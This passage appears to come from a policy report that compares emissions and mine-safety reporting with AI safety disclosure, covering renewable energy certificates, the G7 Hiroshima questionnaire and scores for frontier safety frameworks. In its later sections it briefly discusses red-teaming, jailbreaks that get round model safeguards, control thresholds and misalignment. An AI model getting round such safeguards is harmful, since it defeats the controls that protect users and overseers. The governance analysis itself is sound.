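Emissions figures share a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a Welsh steelworks has the same effect on the climate as a tonne from a German paper mill, so companies can add tonnes together, and fewer is always better. Even this unit needed some agreement, because companies convert several gases into carbon dioxide equivalents using weights set by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Downar and colleagues call greenhouse gases a "relative exception" among sustainability topics, because others, such as labour practices, have no accepted measurement framework. AI safety is more like labour practices, since it has no common unit. Ten careful releases do not cancel out one catastrophic release, and running more tests does not always make a model safer.

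One objection is that emissions can be measured, but experts disagree about what counts as safe AI practice, so a fixed metric might reward companies for following one group's guess.

In the mine study, a citation is a legal record that an inspector found a breach of a written rule. People disagreed about whether following those rules made mines safer, but the reporting law did not depend on resolving that disagreement. Some AI commitments could produce similar records, such as whether a developer finished its tests before release or published its report on time. People can check these facts without agreeing on how much the tests reduce risk.

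But mine injuries were common enough for researchers to check whether they fell along with citations. AI catastrophes are too rare for that check. A developer could improve its testing record for years without anyone learning whether the tests reduced the risk. The objection is therefore strong against any figure presented as a measure of how safe a company is, but much weaker against one that shows only whether the company kept a specific promise.

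The EU's emissions trading system sets out how a factory must calculate its emissions. The EPA allows several methods for calculating emissions from burning fuel, from multiplying the amount of fuel by a standard factor to monitoring the exhaust continuously. Larger units must use the more demanding methods. AI developers have no shared method for safety testing, so passing a test may mean different things at different companies. A regulator could borrow the EPA's approach and require stricter methods for more capable models. Dates are easier to standardise than test scores, but terms such as "release" and "finished" still need definitions.

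Tomar's benchmarking depended on thousands of plants, many of which did the same job as another plant nearby. Only twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments. They could still learn from each other's figures, but an effect of 8 per cent would be very difficult to detect among so few. Counting model releases instead would provide more data, though releases from one company share staff and policies. Detailed reporting also has drawbacks. When the EPA proposed its programme, manufacturers objected that reporting below the level of a whole plant would expose proprietary information. AI developers could make the same objection, and their case would be stronger where the details might help someone misuse a model.

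**Verification and enforcement.** Government inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. In the EU's trading system, accredited independent verifiers check each factory's emissions, partly because a factory could under-report to buy fewer permits. The American emissions-reporting programme is less strict, as plants certify their own figures. The EPA runs automated checks and can fine plants up to $37,500 a day, but it had taken no enforcement action by the time of Tomar's study. Emissions still fell, so frequent punishment may not be necessary if the threat is credible.

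Outside checks on AI developers are weaker than those on mines, where inspectors write the citations. The Seoul commitments created no inspectorate, and under the White House accord each developer hires its own auditor. A developer that misses a test usually has to report the lapse itself.

### Figures and prose in current climate standards

Climate standards now require both figures and prose. IFRS S2, the ISSB's 2023 climate standard, keeps the four themes of the TCFD. A company must report its Scope 1, Scope 2 and Scope 3 emissions in tonnes. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including suppliers and customers. The company must also report figures such as the amount of its assets vulnerable to climate risks and any carbon price it uses in its planning.

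The required prose covers who oversees climate risk, how that risk affects the company's strategy and how the business would cope in different climate scenarios. This structured narrative can supply context that the figures lack. If emissions rose by 20 per cent, for example, the company can explain that it bought a cement works. The figures still need careful reading, since a company can lower one version of its Scope 2 total by buying energy certificates.

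The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) are broader, covering pollution, water, biodiversity, workers and business conduct as well as climate. They use double materiality, meaning that a topic can be material because of its financial effect on the company or because of the company's effect on people and the environment. The climate standard combines figures for Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions with a description of the company's plan for cutting them. The first version of the ESRS, from 2023, contained more than a thousand datapoints, many of them narrative. Companies reported mainly on what they judged material, so reports did not all cover the same topics.

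In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to reduce these duties, arguing that compliance costs were making European companies less competitive. The EU first gave a two-year delay to companies that had not yet started reporting, then cut the number of companies that must report at all. Under a directive published in February 2026, the duty applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). The original law would have covered many companies with as few as 250 employees.

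The standards also became shorter. EFRAG, the advisory body that drafts them, recommended in December 2025 that the Commission cut 61 per cent of the mandatory datapoints. By early July 2026 the Commission had adopted a revised set, along with a voluntary standard for smaller companies, as EUbusiness reported in *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026).

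The Commission had asked for the revision to prioritise quantitative datapoints over narrative text. That fits the evidence from Britain and America, where a few well-defined figures were enough to change behaviour. Cutting the number of companies that must report is harder to defend on the same evidence, because benchmarking works best when many similar sites report. A steelmaker with 900 employees no longer has to publish its emissions under these rules, so its larger competitors may lose a useful comparison.

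## Renewable energy certificates and reported emissions

The best evidence that reporting rules cut emissions concerns the fuel companies burn at their own sites. The reported figure for purchased electricity (Scope 2) is easier to lower, because accounting rules let a company reduce it by buying renewable energy certificates, even if no power station burns less fuel as a result.

### Two figures for the same electricity

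A grid mixes the output of many power stations, so nobody can trace which one supplied a given factory. Accountants need a rule for sharing out the emissions, and most companies use the one set by the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a standard-setter for corporate emissions accounting. Since 2015 its guidance has required many companies to report Scope 2 emissions in two ways, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The *location-based* method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions rate of the grid it draws from. The *market-based* method depends on what the company buys.

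Companies usually prove those purchases with *renewable energy certificates*, which Europeans call guarantees of origin. A wind farm or dam earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it feeds into the grid and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. For each certificate, the buyer counts one MWh of its own electricity use as free of emissions. Brander (2025) points out in *Six things wrong with the GHG Protocol’s proposals for market-based scope 2* that a company can buy its power from a coal plant and its certificates from a wind farm, and the market-based figure will reflect only the certificates.

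Suppose a company uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its location-based figure is 100,000 × 0.4 = 40,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 80 per cent of its use, only the other 20,000 MWh count towards its market-based figure, which falls to 8,000 tonnes. (Strictly, it should count them at the grid's *residual mix*, the average emission rate after removing electricity that other buyers have claimed, which would give a slightly higher figure.) If the certificates came from a dam built in 1960, the dam would have run anyway, so buying them does not reduce the grid's emissions.

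| What the company does | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) | Emissions from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | 40,000 | Unchanged |
| Buys certificates from an old dam for 80% of its use | 40,000 | 8,000 | Unchanged |
| Gets a new wind farm built that supplies 80% of its use | Just under 40,000 | 8,000 | Fall |
| Cuts its use by 80% | 8,000 | 8,000 | Fall |

The market-based figure is the same in the last three rows, although one of those companies did not reduce emissions. The location-based figure shows that company's lack of progress but barely reflects the contribution of the company behind the wind farm. Even with both figures, a reader could not distinguish the company linked to the dam from the one behind the wind farm.

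### What certificates did to reported progress

In a 2022 *Nature Climate Change* paper, Anders Bjørn and colleagues measured the gap for 115 companies whose emissions targets the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had certified as consistent with the Paris Agreement. The companies' combined Scope 2 emissions fell by 31 per cent between 2015 and 2019 as reported, but by only about 10 per cent without certificates, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The reported decline was fast enough for a path to 1.5°C of warming, but the decline without certificates met only a looser path to below 2°C, which SBTi has since dropped. Over the same period, the share of the companies' purchased energy covered by certificates grew from 8 to 27 per cent.

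About two-thirds of the reported cut therefore came from certificates, and *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (University of Edinburgh Business School, 2022) calls that part unlikely to be real. That conclusion depends on a judgement about *additionality*, meaning whether a purchase causes clean generation that would not otherwise have existed. Bjørn thinks most certificate purchases do not, and that the buyers are "taking credit for something that would have happened anyway".

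The study is strong evidence that companies reported larger emissions cuts than changes in their own energy use and their grids produced. It does not show that certificates made companies do less to cut emissions, because it had no comparison group like the ones for British factories or American mines. The companies might have made the same 10 per cent cut without certificates.

A follow-up, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), tested stricter rules on 206 companies. It excluded certificates from plants that were too far away or too old, and certificates from outside a power purchase agreement (PPA), a contract to buy a project's output. With all three restrictions, the companies' combined reported emissions cut shrank only from 21 to 17 per cent, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

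The total changed less than in the first study, partly because the restrictions removed only some certificates. The restrictions also raised some companies' base-year emissions, because those companies were already using weak certificates then. A few companies had since replaced weak certificates with ones that would pass, so stricter rules would show them making more progress. The current market-based figure does not reflect that change.

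### The case for certificates

RECS, a trade association for the certificate market, answered the 2022 paper in *Debate over Scope 2 emissions accounting* (2023). It mainly argues that certificates provide income to renewable producers. European countries issued certificates for well over 800 million MWh in 2022, and prices ranged from about €2 to €10 per MWh. At €6 per MWh, certificates for 800 million MWh would be worth €4.8 billion. Certificates cost producers almost nothing, so nearly all of this would be profit that they could invest in new plants. RECS cites a Dutch government report that found certificate income matters to investment in offshore wind farms now that they get no subsidy.

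RECS also objects to treating additionality as a yes-or-no question. A new wind farm depends on planning permission, interest rates, available workers and a buyer, so no single purchase decides whether it goes ahead. Small companies can rarely sign the long contracts that help developers borrow, so buying certificates separately from the electricity is one of the few ways they can take part.

Both sides agree that certificates bought through a power purchase agreement (PPA) with a new project can directly lead to new generation. Lesley Hunter of the American Council on Renewable Energy (ACORE), an industry body, said this in an E&E News article reprinted by Scientific American, and Bjørn and his co-authors accepted it too. The dispute is mainly about certificates sold separately from the power.

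The critics have the better argument on those. RECS shows that money reaches producers but concedes that whether they build anything with it depends on other factors. A 2023 study by Galzi found that the French system almost exclusively benefited large old hydroelectric plants. Brander adds that investors discount certificate income because future prices are uncertain, so it may not affect whether they build. Still, a €10 certificate probably has more effect than a €2 one, and the effect is unlikely to be exactly zero everywhere.

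RECS is more convincing about the flaws of the location-based method. A company in Norway, where nearly all electricity is hydroelectric, can report almost no emissions without paying for anything beyond its ordinary supply. A company elsewhere may buy Norwegian certificates and report zero as well, so both claim the same hydroelectricity. RECS has also heard from its members that companies often report by only one method, which makes the double counting harder to spot.

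### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding an accurate measure can still make results worse. In plain steps, their argument is this:

1. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them well.
2. On a fixed salary, the worker is willing to put in some effort and has no financial reason to favour either task.
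3. The employer then offers a bonus for the measured task.
4. An hour on that task now pays more than an hour on the other, so the worker moves hours across.
5. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer loses more from its neglect than it gains from the extra measured work.

Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between exam practice and creative work, and pupils benefit in proportion to the hours of one multiplied by the hours of the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus for exam results, the teacher might move to eight hours of exam practice and two of creative work, which gives 8 × 2 = 16. Exam results rise, but the pupils are worse off. The best bonus here may be none, even though the exam is a good measure of what it tests. MIT Sloan reports that Holmström uses teachers as an example.

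For the company in the example above, the measured task is lowering its market-based figure, and the unmeasured task is lowering the grid's emissions. Buying 80,000 certificates at €2 each costs €160,000 and lowers reported emissions by 32,000 tonnes, or €5 per tonne. Getting a wind farm built can take years and commit the company to a price for a decade or more. A manager whose bonus depends on the reported figure therefore has a strong incentive to buy certificates instead.

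The effect occurs only when the two tasks compete for the same money or attention. At the American mines, for example, minor citations fell along with the serious ones that owners had to publish. Fixing a dangerous mine probably reduces both. AI developers could face either situation. A rule that rewards passing a known set of tests may draw staff away from looking for unknown dangers, while a rule that tests must finish before release may give staff more time to do both.

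One remedy is to weaken the reward. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives another: divide the tasks between people, so that one teacher earns a bonus for mathematics scores and another receives a salary for work that is hard to measure. For certificates, Brander proposes improving the measurement. Companies would report purchases in tiers, separating those likely to lead to new generation from cheap certificates from existing plants.

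### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol began revising its guidance in 2022 and consulted on its proposals from October 2025 to January 2026. The proposals would keep both reporting methods but tighten the market-based one. Large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour instead of over a year. The power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller companies would be exempt from hourly matching, and a clause would protect existing contracts.

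The case for hourly matching is that a year's totals can balance while most hours do not. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) calls the shortfall the "timing wedge" and defines it as

> W = E[(ℓ − m)⁺]

where ℓ is the electricity a company uses in an hour, m is the clean electricity it has bought for that hour, and E is the average over all hours. The plus sign means that hours with a surplus count as zero, so they cannot cancel out the others. Take a data centre that uses 100 MWh every hour and buys the output of a solar farm that produces 200 MWh an hour for half the day and nothing for the other half. Annual matching is 100 per cent. But the data centre is 100 MWh short in half of all hours, so W is 50 MWh, or half of its use. The surplus at noon cannot undo the gas that a power station burned at midnight.

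The gap is large in practice. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) compares four big operators of AI data centres, three of which report matching 100 per cent of their annual use with renewable electricity. Google's own hourly score for carbon-free energy in 2024 was 66 per cent.

Most respondents to the consultation did not want hourly matching. Only 22 per cent strongly favoured it, and only 12 per cent of businesses did, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. The main objections were that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that the data and audits would be a burden, and that it should be optional. ACORE's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Public Consultation Response* (2026) opposed the new definitions of Scope 2 and the market-based method. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 per cent of respondents,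 and many of them would bear the costs, so the low support is weak evidence of whether the rule would cut emissions.

RECS raised a better objection, that the hourly figure has the same kind of flaw as the annual one. Two companies could each report 50 per cent hourly matching, one by covering the hours when clean power is scarce and the other by covering those when it is plentiful. The first approach is much harder and more useful, but the figure does not distinguish between them.

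Some of the strongest critics of certificates also oppose the proposal because it does not require additionality. Bjørn, Brander and staff at the nonprofit WattTime signed the *Scientific Accuracy Complaint Against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Proposed Scope 2 Update* (2026), which argues that a company could meet the new conditions with certificates from old plants, as long as the plants were nearby and ran at the right hours. The studies that found benefits from hourly matching mostly assumed that buyers used new plants. In one study of hydrogen production, hourly matching without additionality "lost all of its consequential impact".

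The signatories accept that nobody can establish additionality with certainty, but point to workable substitutes, such as the rule in the American tax credit for clean hydrogen that generally counts only power stations that have been running for less than 36 months. An age limit would itself be a fixed metric that companies could meet without changing much, since some of the new plants would have been built anyway. But unlike hourly matching, it would exclude the 1960 dam.

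In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of settling on one. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation would follow later in the year and the new standard in 2027. Until then, the 2015 guidance still applies.

The delay may also be discouraging companies from buying renewable power. John Powers, a former executive at Schneider Electric, told Trellis that fewer companies had signed power purchase agreements for wind and solar this year, partly because they were waiting for clear rules. He also blamed higher prices, which demand from data centres has pushed up.

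SBTi's new net-zero standard makes hourly matching optional for now. But SBTi will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). A company could still buy the same certificates and claim 100 per cent renewable electricity over the year, but readers would also see how far it fell short hour by hour.

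## The G7 Hiroshima questionnaire for AI companies

The G7 governments chose structured narrative disclosure for AI companies. Their Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework is a voluntary questionnaire about how companies manage the risks of their AI systems. It grew out of the G7's 2023 summit in Hiroshima and the code of conduct for AI developers that followed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers.

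### Thirty-nine questions

The first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, appeared in February 2025. Its 39 questions fall under seven themes:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing systems
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. governing the company and handling incidents
5. marking AI-generated content
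6. funding research on safety and social risks
7. benefiting society

Nearly all the questions are open-ended. Only one is a plain yes/no question, on whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks. Another asks whether the company uses metrics to evaluate risk "and if yes, with what caveats", but no question asks for the results.

Answers have no page limit or set format, and companies choose whether to describe one model or the whole organisation. They tick a box to confirm that their answers are accurate, and no independent party has to verify them. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for going more than a year without reporting. It can also remove one for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its answers, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

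Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give the fullest assessment of the first round in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked in the field. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the responses may not represent the wider AI community. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

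Only five of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments were among the 24: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two other signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, were ineligible because they are from the United Arab Emirates. Most of the other submissions came from technology and telecoms companies, many of them Japanese, and one came from a South Korean preparatory school.

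### Two answers to the same question

Question 1c asks how a company tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. It mentions *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and OpenAI's report of the same title (2025) came out on the same day, with very different answers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
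|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence | About 300 words |
| Content | Directs readers to its own website | Describes human and automated red-teaming |
| Outside testers named | None | US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo |
| Figures | None | Over 100 outside red-teamers, 45 languages and 29 countries, all for GPT-4o |
| Test results | None | None, but links to documents on two models |
| Results that would stop a release | Not stated | Not stated |

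OpenAI's answer is much more informative, but it gives figures only for inputs and nothing on what the testers found. Its one example, GPT-4o, was almost a year old by then and cannot show whether later models were tested the same way. Elsewhere in its submission, OpenAI said that a model with "High" capability in a tracked risk category needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. It did not say which models had reached either level.

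Anthropic's link leads to its Transparency Hub, where the company describes how it identifies risks, so the link is not necessarily evasive. Anthropic labels the hub's account of its safety framework as relevant to the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and a separate Seoul business pledge, so one text serves for all three. But Anthropic can rewrite the page at any time, and someone who follows the link in 2027 may not find what it said in April 2025. This makes changes in its practices harder to track. Anthropic answered a few questions directly, stating for instance that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards.

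Both companies answered yes to the question about incident reports. It was the easiest answer to compare, but it did not distinguish between them.

Length is not a good guide to quality either. Anthropic's submission was 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. The differences partly reflect whether a company copied its existing material into the form or linked to it.

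### Why the reports were hard to compare

The other submissions varied just as much. Bogen and colleagues found that thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that use AI systems). About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links, using some to add detail to answers and others in place of answers.

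Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in force from those they were planning or piloting. Suppose a company writes, "Our approach to safety includes independent audits." It may have commissioned an audit every year since 2023, or it may hope to commission its first next spring. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether the company kept a promise.

Companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, so readers couldn't judge how well any of it worked. Bogen and her co-authors partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company can answer that with a yes and a general description. For example, companies tended to say they had policies on privacy without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

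The study found that several large developers relied on documents they had already published and stayed vague about how their policies worked in practice, even though they had the staff and knowledge to answer in detail. Smaller companies more often answered in the form itself. Many of them described their testing in detail but said little about governance, and some included advertising.

Bogen and her co-authors call this pattern paradoxical, but incentives may explain it. A small company can win customers by looking thorough, while a famous developer gains little from another long document and gives critics more to quote. The finding also covers only what companies wrote for HAIP, and a developer that gave a thin answer there may have published detailed test results elsewhere.

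Companies also have less reason to take part when their reports are hard to compare. In the unravelling argument, good performers disclose because readers can see that they are better than the rest. HAIP readers would struggle to see this, and Bogen's team suspects that companies with weaker practices may prefer reports that are hard to compare. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the questionnaire, fewer than half submitted a report.

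### What participants gained

Companies can benefit from filling in the form even if no one reads their reports. They have to find out who is responsible for what, gather policies from different departments and notice where they have none. Participants told Bogen's team that this was useful, and *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists internal benefits that participants reported. Salesforce, one of the first participants, made a stronger claim in a post titled *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

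This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves. Brookings asked submitters whether the process had encouraged changes to their internal policies but did not report how many said yes. No one has compared participants with similar companies that stayed out, the way researchers did for mines and factories.

The open format also let very different organisations take part. Three of the 24 participants had fewer than ten employees. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A table of fixed metrics designed for frontier developers would have been mostly blank for organisations like these.

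That variety helps to explain why researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. According to Bogen and colleagues, the researchers interviewed eleven participating organisations, most of them Japanese and four American, and then held a meeting with other stakeholders. Participants were also concerned about the trade-off between flexibility and standardisation.

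Companies rarely want to be graded, but their objection is reasonable for a group this mixed. A score that penalised blank answers would mark TELUS Digital down for being honest about what it does, and one that rewarded detail would favour whoever wrote the most. The objection is much weaker for the five frontier developers, which do similar work and made the same promises in Seoul, so a scale for comparing them would not also have to fit a large software company and a school.

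### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched the second version of the questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has 31 numbered questions, each marked with the roles it suits (model developer, application developer or deployer). Most start with tick boxes, followed by a request for an explanation. Several new questions cover AI agents, which can plan and act with some independence. Another new question covers how a company sets thresholds for severe risks, and a footnote mentions the Seoul commitments.

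The tick-boxes are fixed yes/no indicators, so HAIP now mixes fixed metrics with structured narrative. Some of the narrative questions have improved too. Question 2A asks who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need and which approvals they must obtain. This would be harder to answer with boilerplate than the old question about testing. A few items also let companies distinguish plans from practice. For example, companies that use AI agents can tick "Not currently implemented" when asked about controls on those agents. Most questions still lack such an option.

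Version 2.0 does not collect test results. Most questions are followed by a "Metrics used" field, where companies enter a metric's name but not its value. The only quantities on the form are the organisation's size band and an optional estimate of the staff time and money that compliance requires. Companies that publish summaries of their safety evaluations can tick a box and provide a link.

The hypothetical company that released Model D six days before its tests ended could truthfully tick the same boxes for internal and third-party red-teaming as a competitor that finished every test on time. It could also truthfully describe its approval process. The questionnaire has no questions about which models a company released, when their tests ended or whether anyone approved an exception.

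The questionnaire has a similar gap on risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company could complete the form without naming any of the AI risks it faces or saying how it reduces them. The question on thresholds invites companies to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk, but they can skip that part.

The companies that helped write the form may not be satisfied with it either. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft, which took part in the task force behind version 2.0, thinks consistent measurement is still a major gap in the industry.

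According to the OECD, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version at its launch. They included Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Google, which could still submit reports later. The simpler form seems to appeal to more organisations, but turnout from the first task force was poor, so the pledges may not all lead to reports. The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and many small firms, so wider participation may not reveal much more about frontier developers.

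OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page says the next review will draw on submissions received by 1 September 2026. Until that review is published, the case for version 2.0 depends on the questions themselves rather than on evidence that companies give better answers.

### AI risks in annual reports

Listed companies also discuss AI in their annual reports, but they usually have no set questions to answer about it. British law, for example, requires them to describe their principal risks but lets them decide whether AI is one.

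Many more companies now mention AI as a risk in their annual reports. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. In the United States, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found a similar rise in companies' annual filings, from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024.

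Mentions of AI risk have grown faster than the detail in them. Jaworski and Sutton classed only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports as substantive, meaning that they described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Pure boilerplate was also fairly uncommon. Most of the reports that mentioned AI risk fell in between, with sentences such as "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", which identifies a problem but not what the company is doing about it.

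The line between moderate and substantive is subjective, and a single person labelled the passages used to check the model. Still, the gap between 41.2 and 4.3 per cent is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. About a tenth of the reports that mention AI risk have been substantive in each year since 2023, whereas sustainability reports have become steadily thinner.

After checking the model's results by hand, Jaworski and Sutton found descriptions of incidents caused by AI in only four of the 9,821 reports. They think companies report incidents elsewhere, so this count doesn't show how often incidents happen.

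Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) examined the formal reports of 50 large companies, half of them in technology. Eighty per cent covered the risk of cybersecurity breaches, data loss or system failures, but only 32 per cent covered effects on workers and 6 per cent effects on national or global security. Companies often listed risks such as bias without indicating how likely or severe they were, and almost none of the information on social effects was quantitative. Some companies mentioned publishing model or system cards, which describe a model and its test results, but left out the findings. HAIP submissions have the same weakness when they link to a result instead of stating it.

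Saeri and colleagues checked which of 24 AI risks companies acknowledged in their annual reports and other public documents. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed for it to count, but 32 per cent of the top 100 did not acknowledge any of the 24.

The risks companies acknowledged were generally not the ones experts considered most severe. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, eleven acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the danger of developers racing each other at the expense of safety.

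One likely reason is that companies write annual reports for investors. Discrimination can lead to lawsuits against the company, while much of the harm from a race between developers would fall on everyone else. Saeri and his co-authors make a similar argument and propose a standard list of risks for all large companies, with additions for particular industries and roles in AI.

Set questions seem to lead companies to cover more topics. In its HAIP submission, OpenAI discussed biological and cyber attacks, human oversight and how it tests its models' autonomy. HAIP submissions are only loosely comparable with the *Unmitigated?* sample, because HAIP participants volunteered and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies. But companies that answered the questionnaire at least had to address testing, even if only with a link.

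## Safety frameworks, their scores and their revisions

Safety frameworks are mostly narrative, but outsiders can score every framework on the same fixed questions, whether or not the companies want a score. The carbon and mine-safety laws made companies supply the figures, whereas here researchers produce them and can use only what companies have chosen to publish.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

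*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk, assesses frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs itself, with equal weight for each of these four areas. SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion and published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

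Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent and G42 third with 24 per cent. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion from its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

Companies could improve most by copying each other in governance, where combining the best answers would give a score of 75 per cent, while the median company scores 20 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so these are known practices that most developers have not adopted. In risk analysis, combining the best answers would give only 39 per cent, probably because nobody has yet worked out how to do much of it for AI.

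The 54 per cent may be slightly too high. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best answer came from a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in model capabilities. Such a company may find an ambitious promise easier to make because it faces less pressure to carry it out. Naver, for example, tied with OpenAI for the highest score on board-level risk committees, at 90 per cent, but scored only 10 per cent overall.

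The low scores also depend on the criteria. SaferAI took them from its own proposal for managing AI risk, which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, and it calls the benchmark aspirational. A company that managed risk sensibly in some other way would lose marks. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework, so G42 may have placed third partly because it knew what SaferAI was looking for.

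SaferAI acknowledges that it scored written commitments, not conduct, and the two can differ. xAI, for instance, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Conversely, a company with strong internal controls but a short framework would score badly. The criteria also assess whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is adequate. A developer could earn full marks for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it in time.

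The scores are more dependable for showing what the frameworks leave out. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Fixed metrics have the same weakness, but it is a little surprising in documents that companies could write however they liked. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did describe a dedicated effort to spot new categories of risk. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, either.

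### Risk indicators and control indicators

Several of the criteria rely on a scheme from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, most of whom also worked at SaferAI. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, usually something a model can do. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. An if-then rule joins them, as in this invented example:

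> If a model completes 60 per cent of a set of expert hacking tasks, then its safeguards must block at least 80 per cent of attempts to use it against critical infrastructure.

The two thresholds should follow from a *risk tolerance*, the most risk that a company, or ideally a regulator, will accept. One of the team's examples is a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Suppose experts think that a model at the 60 per cent threshold would create a 50 per cent chance if it had no safeguards, and that blocking attempts lowers the chance in proportion. If *b* is the share of attempts blocked, the developer needs

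> 50% × (1 − b) ≤ 10%

so *b* must be at least 80 per cent. Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold, the third follows. If its best safeguards block only half of all attempts, it has to stop at a model that would create a 20 per cent chance without them. Campos and colleagues think frontier developers are usually in this position, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks and the main thing a company can vary is how capable its model is.

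The 50 per cent figure is the weak point because it is an expert's guess. Aviation's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours has a firmer basis, since aircraft fly often enough for engineers to learn from failures. But writing down a guess gives other experts a specific figure to dispute, which they would not have with a phrase like "acceptable risk".

SaferAI found few numbers of this kind in the frameworks. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No company scored above 10 per cent for numerical targets on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI had one of the clearest capability thresholds, which covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model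 crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

### The White House promises

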